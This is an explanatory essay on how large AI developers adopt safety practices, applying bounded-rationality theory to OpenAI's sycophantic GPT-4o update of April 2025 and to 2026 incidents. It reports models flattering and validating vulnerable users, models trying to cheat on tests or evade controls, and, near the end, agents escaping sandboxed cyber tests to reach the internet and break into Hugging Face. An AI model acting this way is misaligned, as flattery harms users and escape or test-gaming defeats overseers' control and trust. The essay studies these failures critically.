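# How safety practices get adopted inside large AI developers

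## How large AI developers make safety decisions, and what bounded rationality means

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, must repeatedly decide which precautions to take. A safety practice is any technique, test, rule or review that a developer uses to reduce harm from its AI systems. In training, a developer can reward a model for declining to help someone build a weapon. Before launch, it can pay outsiders to try to make the model misbehave. After launch, it can use a second program to scan conversations for signs of fraud. Security practices include limiting which employees may copy the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. A governance practice might require a named executive to approve a model's test results before release.

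Whether a developer adopts a safety practice depends on more than its quality. A technique can work, cost little and still go unused for years, while a weaker one becomes part of the launch process a week after someone proposes it. The unused technique may have had a flaw that only insiders could see, or perhaps nobody with the power to adopt it ever compared the two. The second possibility is relevant to research on bounded rationality, which studies how people make decisions when they mean to choose well but have limited time, information and capacity to process it.

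### Who takes part

A new safety practice usually needs the cooperation of several groups. Research teams train the models, so any change to training goes through them. Product teams are responsible for launch dates and customer complaints. Safety teams design the tests and debate what the results mean, security teams protect the systems and model weights, and lawyers focus on liability and regulators. Senior leaders allocate staff and computing power and settle disputes that teams cannot resolve themselves. The board oversees the leaders and has formal authority to overrule them. A company may also set up a standing body for safety decisions, such as a board committee or a panel of executives that reviews launches. Some of these bodies can only advise, while others can delay a release.

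Mahoney (1991), in *Organizational Economics Within the Conversation of Strategic Management*, lists the ways organizations cope with the limits of individual minds: they divide tasks, write standard procedures, delegate decisions, open channels of communication and train their members in common values. These methods let a developer build a large model even though no single person could follow everything that goes into it.

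The drawback is that people come to see the company through their own work. Herbert Simon's Nobel lecture in economics, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), describes some evidence for this. Simon and a colleague, DeWitt Dearborn, had data on how businessmen read a description of one company's difficulties. Sales and accounting executives identified a sales problem, while manufacturing executives identified a problem of internal organization. One casebook exercise is weak evidence, but the same thing could easily happen at an AI developer. When a model gives out dangerous chemistry advice, a researcher may see bad training data where a lawyer sees a gap in the terms of use, and they will look for different practices.

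### Simon's argument against the fully rational chooser

Simon came to bounded rationality through a study of public recreation in Milwaukee in 1934 and 1935. The school board and the city's public works department ran the recreation program together. The heads of the two agencies agreed about its aims and did not seem to be fighting over territory, yet they constantly quarrelled over how to divide spending between maintaining the playgrounds and supervising the children. The remedy in Simon's economics books was to shift money from one use to the other until the last dollar spent on each did equal good.

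Simon concluded that the managers could not do this because nobody could measure how much good a dollar did in either use. The public works administrator saw a playground as a patch of green in a gray city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children played under adult guidance. When people cannot tell how their possible actions affect an organization's real goal, they judge those actions by their effect on a smaller goal. Simon called this subgoal identification.

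AI developers face a worse form of the Milwaukee problem. To balance spending at the margin, a developer would have to know how much harm its staff would prevent by spending another month on testing, and how much by spending that month on security. The gravest harms these practices guard against are rare or have never happened, so developers have little data for estimating either amount. Teams can see test scores and the number of blocked requests, so it is natural for them to base decisions on those measures.

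Simon drew on cases like this one to object to the fully rational chooser of economic theory. Such a chooser has to know every option, know or compute the consequences of each, be certain how it values those consequences now and in the future, and compare them all on a single scale, however unlike they are. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon wrote that there was no evidence that people perform these computations, or can perform them, in choices of any complexity. He illustrated the scale of the problem with chess, where a sequence of sixteen moves from the middle of a game, eight by each player, allows about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking only for lines that led to a clearly won position, he cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100. The launch of a new model lacks the fixed rules and agreed definition of winning that chess has.

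### Satisficing, with numbers

Simon proposed that people set a standard and take the first option that meets it, instead of doing all this computing. He called this satisficing. He called the standard the chooser's aspiration level, a term he took from psychology.

His own example was a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Suppose that one offer arrives each day, that it is equally likely to be $12,000, $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000, and that the owner must sell by the third day. An optimiser works backward from the end. On day three the owner takes whatever comes, which is worth $15,000 on average, so on day two only an offer above $15,000 is worth taking. Half of all offers clear that bar, and those average $17,000. The other half send the owner on to day three. The prospect of reaching day two with the house unsold is therefore worth

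½ × $17,000 + ½ × $15,000 = $16,000,

and on day one the owner should turn down anything below $16,000. Followed from the start, this policy brings in $16,500 on average.

A satisficer who holds out for $15,000, and sells at any price on the last day, also gets $16,500 on average. This rule of thumb does as well as optimising because $15,000 happens to be the right standard. With a standard of $13,000, the average falls by about $560. The main difference between the two sellers is that the optimiser needs to know the probabilities of all future offers. Simon suggested that a seller without them will start with a high price, watch what offers come in and adjust, without ever calculating a probability.

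Developers usually compare safety practices on more than one measure. In Simon's model, an option is satisfactory if it meets a separate minimum on every measure, so the chooser never has to decide how much of one measure is worth how much of another. Suppose a developer wants a filter that catches at least 90% of dangerous requests, blocks no more than 1% of harmless ones and is ready within two weeks. The figures below are invented.

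| Filter, in the order examined | Dangerous requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Ready in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.5% | 5 days |
| B | 92% | 0.8% | 10 days |
| C | 99% | 0.2% | 9 days |

The team rejects A, adopts B and stops looking, so it never considers C, which is better than B on every count. If C had come up first, the company would have adopted it. A satisficing developer can therefore miss the better practice without anyone making a mistake by the standards they were using, and the result depends heavily on the order in which options come up. Simon admitted that he had no theory to predict that order, except where the environment sets it, as it does for someone selling a house. Timing, advocacy and attention affect which safety practices are adopted largely because they help determine the order.

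In Simon's account, the standard for a satisfactory option rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. A chooser who finds nothing satisfactory can lower the standard or widen the search, and more persistent choosers rely more on widening the search. If no filter catches 90% of dangerous requests, one developer will keep looking while another will decide that 80% is enough. Both will appear to have met their standards to an outsider who sees only the launch.

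Economists replied that search can itself be optimised. Under George Stigler's rule, people keep looking until the expected gain from another look no longer covers its cost. By that rule, the team that stopped at B may have stopped at the right time. Simon conceded that if standards keep adjusting, satisficing might in the long run be equivalent to optimal choice once search costs are counted. But he objected that Stigler's rule requires people to estimate the costs and returns of further search in a situation already too complicated for them. The team has no way of knowing that C exists, so it can't estimate what finding it would be worth.

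### Four ideas about organizations

The 1955 model describes a single decision-maker. The economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March extended it to whole companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They treated the firm as a coalition of people and groups who want different things, and whose continuous bargaining produces what are treated as the firm's goals (Augier, 2009, *Cyert, March, and the Carnegie School*). Four ideas from the book matter for safety practices.

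**Conflicts between goals are only partly settled.** A company can function for years without agreeing on its goals. *Content and process* (2023), a review of research on conflict in organizations, describes three ways this happens. Leaders delegate, so each department pursues its own goal. They also attend to goals in turn, such as growth this quarter and safety after an incident, so they don't have to rank them. Finally, they build up slack, meaning more money, staff or time than the work requires, so rival groups can all have some. In an AI company, spare computing power would serve the same purpose. When there is plenty, safety researchers and product teams can both run their experiments, but when it runs short, the conflict between their goals returns.

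The review reports a study by Gaba and Greve (2019), which found that airlines responded more strongly to poor safety performance when their profits were low, even though replacing aircraft models with poor safety records is expensive. In contrast, Rowley and colleagues (2016) studied corporate governance ratings and found that firms that did badly on both profit and the rating were the least likely to adopt the practices that the rating rewarded. Both findings may reflect managers under pressure serving whichever goal they think the company's survival depends on. A crash can put an airline out of business, but companies rarely fail because of a poor governance score. If this carries over to AI, a developer that is short of money will protect its safety work only if its leaders believe that an accident could end the company.

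**Organizations avoid uncertainty.** Cyert and March found that managers prefer reacting to recent feedback over forecasting, and that they rely on plans, contracts and industry customs to make other people's behavior predictable. So a safety practice that addresses last week's complaints has an advantage over one that protects against a harm of unknown probability that may arrive in two years. It also helps if competitors already use the practice, because following an industry custom doesn't require a forecast.

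Companies look for new solutions mainly when performance falls below their aspiration level, the level below which they consider themselves to be failing, and they stop looking when performance recovers. Cyert and March called this problemistic search. As a result, few people look for practices that would prevent a failure nobody has had yet.

**Organizations learn by adjusting their targets and rules.** A company stores its experience in standard procedures. Augier writes that a solution that has worked well joins the repertoire, and people can easily reuse it when a similar problem appears. Companies change their procedures when results disappoint and adjust their targets with experience. Reusing old solutions is efficient, but it also favors existing practices. A safety team facing a new risk is likely to start with the test it already knows how to run, whether or not that test suits the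 risk.

Simon and March were interested in different failings, though they are usually grouped together. According to Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, Simon asked why organizations are more rational than their members, and his answer centered on the limits of individual minds. March asked why organizations are less rational than their members, and he emphasized conflicting interests. Gibbons thinks both are needed but finds March's question more useful for understanding real organizations.

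Simon treats information as scarce and hard to process. Cyert and March add that people slant it, in "attempts to manipulate information as a device for manipulating the decision", and that listeners learn to correct for the slant. A safety team that expects product managers to discount its warnings has a reason to state them more strongly, which gives the product managers a reason to discount them further. This theory therefore covers some office politics, and an episode of infighting at an AI company does not count against it. That breadth is also a weakness, because a theory that allows for both honest confusion and self-interest is hard to prove wrong.

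### The view to beat

On the optimising account, a developer adopts the practices that give the most safety per unit of cost, so a practice that goes unused was less effective or more expensive than its supporters believed.

Some evidence that seems to show people maximize fits bounded rationality just as well. Simon's example was that people buy less of a good when its price rises, which economists took as a sign that consumers maximize. But Gary Becker, a defender of the classical theory, had shown that many other decision rules, some of them quite irrational, produce the same pattern, because a higher price reduces what people can afford however they choose. Similarly, a finding that AI developers adopt cheap safety practices more often than expensive ones would prove very little, because a satisficer with a budget would do the same. Distinguishing the two accounts requires evidence of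 how people made the decision, including which options they examined, in what order, and why they stopped looking.

The speed of change also matters. Mahoney quotes Simon's analogy of pouring molasses into an irregular bowl. If the bowl stands still, its shape is enough to predict where the molasses will settle. If someone is shaking the bowl, or if the question is where the molasses will be before it settles, one also has to know how thick it is and how fast it flows. The optimising account may well describe where safety practices end up after ten quiet years, but AI developers have not had such a period. The two accounts differ about what happens in the years between a practice being ready and a company adopting it.

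### What outsiders can know

Company decisions are hard to observe directly in any industry. Simon complained that field studies of them are slow and expensive, and that researchers struggle to get satisfactory access. AI developers have trade secrets to protect, so they are unlikely to offer better access. Most of what outsiders know about their decisions comes from five kinds of material.

The most detailed account of a failure is often the post-mortem that the company itself publishes, because its writers have the logs and can question the people involved. But the company chooses which failures to write up, and hindsight makes the missed warning look more obvious than it was at the time. The writers also have an incentive to settle on a cause that the company has already fixed.

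Testimony in court or before a legislature is valuable because witnesses can be punished for lying. But they answer the questions that lawyers or politicians choose to ask, and many have a stake in the outcome. Journalists can reach employees who are afraid to speak publicly, and they sometimes obtain internal documents. Their unnamed sources may have grievances, though, and a quarrel makes a better story than a safety test everyone agreed to, so a history of AI safety based on news reports would make conflict look more common than it was.

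Researchers can ask about those ordinary decisions in interviews, but people remember their reasons as tidier than they were and describe a choice that owed much to luck as a considered one. Like Dearborn and Simon's executives, someone from the safety team and someone from the product team may both describe the same launch honestly yet disagree about what the problem was.

Published policies have exact wording and usually a date, so a reader can compare versions and see when a commitment was added or removed. But a policy is a promise, and staff may do less than it requires, a gap that organization theorists call decoupling. Staff may also have followed a practice for a year before anyone wrote it down.

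All five kinds of material deal mostly with things that companies did or argued about doing. A practice that nobody considered produces no incident report, testimony or leak. When a company lacks a practice, it is very hard to tell from outside whether nobody considered it or the company examined it carefully and turned it down.

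## Which risks get attention before a launch

A risk that employees have studied and argued about for years can still play no part in a launch decision, because the people who approve the launch have limited time and work from the numbers in front of them that day. Ocasio (1997) built a theory on this observation in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, arguing that explaining what a firm does requires explaining how it distributes its decision makers' attention.

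### From attention to action

Ocasio's theory starts from the claim that what decision makers do depends on what they focus on. This includes both issues (the problems, opportunities and threats they recognize) and answers (the proposals, routines and projects they could respond with). Focusing on one thing makes people quicker to act on it and slower to notice anything else. Habit is a partial exception, since an experienced driver no longer has to think about changing gear. Similarly, a safety test that runs automatically on every new model doesn't depend on anyone remembering to consider the risk.

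What people focus on depends in turn on their situation. Ocasio's evidence came from field experiments on littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his collaborators. People littered less in a clean place than in a dirty one, but they littered even less when a clean place had a single piece of litter on the ground or when they saw a stranger drop something there. The lone piece of litter probably reminded them of the rule, since they would have littered more if they had been copying the stranger. Similarly, an engineer who complains about a flattering chatbot at lunch may approve it in a meeting whose agenda lists every benchmark but doesn't mention flattery.

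An organization's rules, budgets and job descriptions determine which issues go to which meeting, who attends and what they read beforehand. In Ocasio's example, production problems become more prominent when a committee meets at a factory, while an off-site location often helps people challenge old ideas. The agenda and the length of the meeting also limit what members can discuss. An attention channel is any regular meeting, metric, report or review through which an issue can reach decision makers. At an AI developer, these channels include weekly usage figures, the launch review and the test scores that go into that review.

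If Ocasio is right, two developers whose leaders care equally about a risk may treat it very differently because only one has a channel for it. Joseph et al. (2024), in *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm*, call his view influential, but it can easily become circular. If managers' attention is inferred from their actions, the two will always match. A fair test has to measure attention separately from the decision.

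### Taking goals in turn

Attention also shifts over time because, as Cyert and March observed, companies attend to conflicting goals one at a time. Each decision then looks sensible by the standard in use that month, although nobody has decided how much of one goal to give up for another.

Working through priorities in order works tolerably well when leaders reach a neglected goal before much goes wrong. It is riskier for a developer that plans to keep building stronger models and to stop if one looks dangerous, because stopping takes preparation. Someone has to notice the danger while the signs are still ambiguous, managers need other work for the researchers whose project has stopped, and researchers who disagree with the pause can leave for a competitor. Leaders who rank this preparation seventh probably won't get to it in time. It would have to rank in the top three or so, though that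 number is a guess based on how hard it is to change a company's culture. Leaders can also save attention by turning a priority into a routine, but a routine only covers the dangers that somebody anticipated when setting it up.

### What the chemical industry and the aviation regulator noticed

Hoffman and Ocasio (2001), in *Not All Events Are Attended Equally*, asked why the US chemical industry noticed some environmental events and ignored others. They grouped eight events into pairs of similar ones. They measured the industry's attention by counting articles in its trade journal, *Chemical Week*, and used two newspapers to measure outsiders' attention. The counts below are for the year after each event.

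| Event | *Chemical Week* | *New York Times* | *Wall Street Journal* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuyahoga River fire, 1969 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Love Canal health emergency, 1978 | 10 | 35 | 0 |
| *Burmah Agate* oil spill, 1979 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, 1989 | 2 | 124 | 108 |
| First Earth Day, 1970 | 3 | 31 | 5 |
| Earth Day anniversary, 1990 | 6 | 33 | 2 |
| *Silent Spring* published, 1962 | 10 | 21 | 4 |
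| *The Limits to Growth* published, 1972 | 1 | 14 | 3 |

The two tankers each spilled almost 11 million gallons of oil, so size can't explain the difference in coverage. Newspaper coverage doesn't explain the industry's attention either, since the *Exxon Valdez* was covered heavily in newspapers but barely appeared in *Chemical Week*.

Hoffman and Ocasio identified two triggers for industry attention. One was outsiders holding the industry accountable. At Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls built on and around 21,800 tons of buried chemical waste, newspapers blamed the Hooker chemical company. When oily waste caught fire on the Cuyahoga River, however, the Cleveland press treated it as an embarrassment to the city and named no company. The other trigger was insiders worrying about the industry's image. *Chemical Week* covered the *Exxon Valdez* mainly because of the chemicals used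 to break up the oil, whose success or failure would reflect on the industry.

The study covers only eight events, and half of them were included because they were famous. The evidence that insiders worried about their image comes from the same journal whose articles were used to measure attention, so the coverage may have caused the worry. A chemical trade journal also had good reason to write more about Love Canal, which raised the question of who would pay to clean up other waste sites, than about a burning tanker. Still, the study shows that the size of a harm was a poor predictor of whether the industry discussed it, and that who might be blamed was a better one. For AI, this suggests that a developer's leaders will hear sooner about a harm that journalists can blame on one named product than about an equal harm spread across the industry.

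Unlike a trade journal, a regulator has to act on problems. Sullivan (2010), in *Competition and Beyond*, studied airline safety rules at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from 1983 to 2000, using docket numbers to follow each rule from proposal to final version. She separated problems involving people from problems involving things such as aircraft. When the agency was choosing which rules to propose, the two kinds competed for attention, and the kind with more new problems got it. When the agency was later finishing rules, new problems of any kind sped up the work.

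Sullivan found that additional problems raised the likelihood that the FAA would finalize a rule by 4.4%, according to a summary by her university, HKUST (2011). The effect was stronger when the airline industry was performing badly. She found no significant relation between a rule's importance and whether the agency finalized it. When it faced urgency, the agency also turned to less complex rules, such as those that involved fewer interest groups.

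An effect of 4.4% is modest, and important rules may simply take longer to write well. But the pattern would be worrying at an AI developer, where a run of complaints about an easily fixed fault could lower the priority of a serious and complicated risk.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model too flattering. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The case is unusually well documented. OpenAI published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the launch. The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for an investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025).

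A researcher had warned about "sycophant models" in 2021, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's own Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders began to get puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any person ever had. Altman forwarded the messages to a few deputies and asked them to look into it. The warning had reached the company's leaders, but emails to them had no fixed connection to the launch process. The team that investigated misuse of ChatGPT was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search for signs of psychological distress.

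OpenAI put new versions through four kinds of check before launch:

- Offline evaluations score the model's answers to fixed sets of questions on such things as math, coding and personality.
- In expert testing, which staff call a "vibe check", experienced employees talk to the model and judge how it behaves.
- Safety evaluations can block a launch. They dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, but also covered answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide. OpenAI was extending its tests for hallucination and deception too, but it used those more to track progress than to block anything.
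- In an A/B test, a small number of users get the new model, and the company looks at their ratings, preferences and usage.

OpenAI engineers made many versions of the April update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers from a version that employees called HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. By then the return rate had become an important measure at OpenAI. The company had hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023, although some staff could not see why usage mattered.

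The two accounts differ on what the expert testers reported. OpenAI writes that some testers said the model "felt" slightly off and some were more concerned about its tone and style, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team that ran the vibe check, Model Behavior, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be accurate, since OpenAI concedes that staff had been discussing the risk for a while, and a risk can be discussed on Slack without being reported as a finding in a launch review.

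| Channel | Signal | Role in the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Good scores | Helped select the finalists |
| Safety evaluations | Good scores, but no test for sycophancy | Could block the launch |
| A/B test | Users liked HH and returned more often | Favored HH over the other finalists |
| Expert testing | The model "felt" slightly off | Advice that leaders could overrule |
| Slack discussion | Worry about sycophancy | No formal role |
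| Research on emotional reliance | Evidence on related risks | No formal role |
| Emails to executives | Users in strange, intense conversations | No formal role |

OpenAI's safety researchers had studied emotional reliance with a team at MIT, analyzing survey responses from more than 4,000 users and running a month-long study of 981 people. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not prove that heavy use is harmful, because lonely people may use chatbots more. But it was a reason to be cautious about treating a higher return rate as good news. OpenAI had not yet made this kind of research part of its launch process.

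OpenAI says its final decision was whether to hold back HH, an update with good test results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched HH because users in the A/B test had liked it.

The A/B test result was weaker evidence than it looked, because the test counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training reward based on the same kind of ratings. A model trained to win approval was likely to get it in the test even if its answers didn't deserve it. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes also weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

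The rollout started on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The optimising account does not explain the missing test very well, since Anthropic had built such a test three years earlier and OpenAI was already working on its own. It applies better to the launch decision, because light testing might be reasonable when a company can undo a launch in a day.

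### What OpenAI changed afterward

OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had written were too sycophantic. But GG had measured gains in math, science and coding that the company did not want to lose, and these once more counted for more than its sycophancy, which had no score. OpenAI made GG the default again for hundreds of millions of people.

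The company promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and flaws in personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give expert testers more weight, sometimes test updates with volunteers first, and explain each update's known limitations.

OpenAI kept its promise to test for sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025, gives sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main version of GPT-5, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, grants that subtler flattery is a large improvement in the short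 run, but warns that such training may teach a model to flatter people without their noticing, which could improve the score while making the underlying problem worse.

OpenAI took longer to introduce tests for emotional dependency. In August, it wrote that the issue was important but apparently rare and hard to measure, and that it was still working on reliable benchmarks. In October, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, it introduced a set of tests for emotional reliance with its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).

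OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative grounds is much harder to check. If OpenAI held back a model because it felt wrong to testers, it would not publish a system card for it, and outsiders might never hear about the model.

OpenAI attended to its goals one at a time, much as Cyert and March would expect. Over the summer it worked on protecting vulnerable users, and GPT-5 was less validating than its predecessor, but some users found it cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Altman had said that the company had been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues, so it may have been sensible to move on to the next problem. From a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release,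 the safety team estimated that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. As far as outsiders know, though, the company set no target or deadline for reducing that figure, as it had for raising usage.

A new channel also needs enough people to handle what comes through it. OpenAI now searches conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm, but the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

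Outsiders have since tried to hold OpenAI accountable, the first of Hoffman and Ocasio's triggers. By November 2025 the company faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, and the Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was in use for only a few days, so it cannot explain most of these. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and other subjects (Tech Times, *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe*, 2026). California's attorney general sued in November, accusing the company of deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Legal demands like these probably ensure that OpenAI's lawyers will consider sycophancy, whatever the product team measures.

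### The case for trusting the numbers

OpenAI had some good reasons to prefer numbers. Its vibe checks depend on judgment and taste, and if a single uneasy tester could stop a launch, launches would depend on who happened to be testing. Testers have presumably felt uneasy about other updates that turned out fine, and nobody writes post-mortems about those. Suppose, for illustration, that testers object to ten updates a year and only one has a serious fault. Always obeying the testers would delay nine good updates to stop one bad one. That might be well worth it, but the company can't tell unless it records past objections and how they turned out.

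Aviation offers some support for this argument. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, wrote that the FAA typically faces political pressure to act immediately after an accident, and that this has sometimes led it to take corrective action that was otherwise unjustified. The committee wanted the agency to set its priorities using accident and incident data. Safety staff can also use numbers to resist pressure from their own managers, who can talk a tester out of a feeling more easily than they can explain away a score that breaches a limit everyone agreed on months earlier.

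However, accident data exist because aircraft have crashed. A company that follows only the numbers in effect ignores any risk that nobody has measured. As a compromise, testers could write down specific objections before the A/B results arrive, and whoever approves the launch could answer them in writing. After a few dozen launches, the company would have a fair idea of how often its testers are right.

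The attention-based view predicts that a developer will act on a risk that has a metric and a regular review before a larger risk that has neither. OpenAI's work in 2025 fits this loosely. It had published a score for sycophancy by August but did not publish one for emotional dependency, arguably the graver problem, until October. But sycophancy had also just embarrassed the company in public, and a failure can start a search for fixes even without a metric. A better test would compare two risks that have not yet caused a scandal. If developers repeatedly held back models with good scores because of a large risk they could not yet measure, the prediction would be wrong.

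## How a failure starts the search for a fix

OpenAI promised to test its updates for sycophancy only after the April 2025 launch embarrassed the company, although Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. We would expect this sequence from problemistic search, in which an organization starts looking for a fix when results fall short and stops when they recover. The practices a developer adopts therefore depend partly on which failures it happens to have had.

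### Looking close to home

Cyert and March called problemistic search simple-minded, meaning that people start with a simple idea of the cause and keep it until it fails. They look first near the symptom, so if sales fall in one region, they examine that region's sales office. They also prefer fixes close to what the company already does, such as adjusting a procedure rather than replacing it. If neither approach works, they turn to more distant explanations and to parts of the organization too weak to resist a cut or a new rule.

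If a chatbot tells someone how to make a poison, the quickest fix is to block that request, and the next quickest is to retrain an existing filter. Finding out why the model learned to answer such requests takes much longer and may require work from a training team with its own deadlines.

The training and hopes of the people investigating also bias the search. A product manager hopes to find a cause that can be fixed without delaying the launch, while a safety researcher may see the same incident as an argument for a project that leaders rejected last year. Even if both are honest, the diagnosis can depend on whom leaders ask first.

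*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers look for fixes too close to the symptom. Most work on AI safety, it argues, tries to improve components through better models, more benchmarks and added filters. Research on disasters such as the Challenger explosion points instead to how organizations handled risks that some staff already knew about. This is a fair warning, but sometimes only a component needs fixing. If a filter misses dangerous requests in Portuguese because it wasn't trained on Portuguese, the developer needs to add Portuguese data, and reviewing the company's culture would waste time.

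### A target that follows results

A search can also end because the target has come down. A simple version of Cyert and March's rule for adjusting targets is

A(t) = a·A(t−1) + (1−a)·P(t−1),

where A is the aspiration level, P is performance, t is the current period and a is a number between 0 and 1. The closer a is to 1, the more firmly the organization holds to its old target.

Suppose a developer scores its models for safety every quarter on an invented scale of 0 to 100. Its first target is 88, and it scores 80. With a = 0.5, the next target is halfway between the two, at 84.

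| Quarter | Aspiration | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 80 | −8 |
| 2 | 84 | 82 | −2 |
| 3 | 83 | 83 | 0 |

By the third quarter, the score has risen three points and the target has fallen five, so the eight-point gap has closed and the search stops. The target fell to 83 without anyone at the company having to decide that 83 was safe enough.

If a were 0.9, the same scores would leave a gap of about 3.7 points in the third quarter, and people would still be looking for a fix. A minimum score written into a published policy works like a = 1 until someone rewrites the policy. Cyert and March's full rule also includes the performance of comparable organizations, so a developer would find it harder to accept a score of 83 if its competitors all scored 90, and may feel no pressure to improve if they all scored 75.

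The rule works badly for rare disasters, because a developer that measures its safety by the number of catastrophes it has caused will appear perfectly safe until the first one happens.

### Railroads, airlines and rockets

Transport companies have accidents often enough for researchers to study how the companies learn from them. In *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, Dahlin and Baum (2007) analyzed the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. A railroad benefited more from its own operating and accident experience when its accident rate was near its aspiration level. When the rate was further from that level, the railroad benefited less from its own experience and more from other railroads' experience. This qualifies the idea that people look for solutions near what they already know, since a big enough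 surprise seems to make them search more widely.

*My Accident or Yours?*, a chapter by Dahlin and Baum, distinguishes four ways an organization can learn from failures. It can analyze its own accidents, copy how other organizations responded to their own accidents, adopt recommendations from an outside agency that investigated a particular accident, or follow regulations based on patterns across the whole system. The last two need an investigator with access to more than one company's records.

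Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied accidents and lesser incidents at US commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose earlier errors had varied causes later had fewer accidents than airlines whose errors had similar causes. This is probably because people who repeatedly see the same cause settle on a familiar explanation, while varied causes lead them to argue and investigate further. If so, an AI developer whose incidents all come from one badly configured system may learn less from them than it would from the same number of incidents with varied causes.

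Madsen and Desai (2010) found in *Failing to Learn?* that orbital launch organizations learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and that what they learned from failure lost its value more slowly. The size of the failure also affected how much they learned. AI developers have many uneventful launches and few serious accidents, so by this finding they learn little about safety from most of their experience.

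How hard a company searches for a fix after a failure also depends on its other goals. Gaba and Greve found that airlines responded more strongly to poor safety when profits were low, which suggests that the same accident rate can start a vigorous search in one year and a weak one in another.

Some of this apparent learning may be an illusion. A company that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, whatever it does, so simply comparing the two years exaggerates how much it learned. Studies that follow accumulated experience over decades are less prone to this error. Some of the airlines' improvement is also due to public investigators who publish the causes of crashes, so an AI developer that investigates itself may do worse.

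### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in harm but, through luck, did not. It gives an organization a chance to learn about a danger without suffering the damage. But because the result was acceptable, Cyert and March's theory implies that a near miss may never start a search for a fix.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested how people interpret near misses. In one experiment, participants rated a spacecraft project manager whose mission had escaped disaster by luck about as highly as one whose mission had simply succeeded, and higher than one whose mission had failed, even though the manager's decisions were the same in each case. In another, people who knew that similar risks had turned out well before were more willing to take a risk with a simulated Mars rover. They felt safer although the stated odds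 of failure had not changed.

Organizations may do better than volunteers in an experiment, who lack the colleagues, logs and checklists of a real engineering team. But AI developers also had near misses. When OpenAI disclosed a serious breach in July 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had already described models trying to cheat on tests or evade controls. Those attempts had done little visible damage.

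### The cybersecurity test incidents of 2026

Before releasing a model, developers need to know how good it is at attacking computer systems. They or their contractors set up a simulated network, turn off the model's usual cyber safeguards and tell it to find a hidden piece of information. Most of these tests are supposed to run without internet access. During 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got out of such tests and into real organizations' systems.

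OpenAI's first repair is an example of the stopping rule. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents had been misusing an internal software service to communicate and reach the internet, and on July 4 their activity crashed it. The security team removed exposed credentials, closed a weakness it knew about, and rebuilt the service. The cybersecurity tests then resumed, but by July 8 the agents were back on the internet. Over the following days they got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

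An outage started the search for a fix, and rebuilding the service ended the outage. OpenAI says it did not yet understand what the agents' behavior meant for containment and alignment. Another internal team had seen some of this behavior in late May, but the leaders handling the outage did not see its significance. The unauthorized access in May was a near miss, since it had caused no obvious harm.

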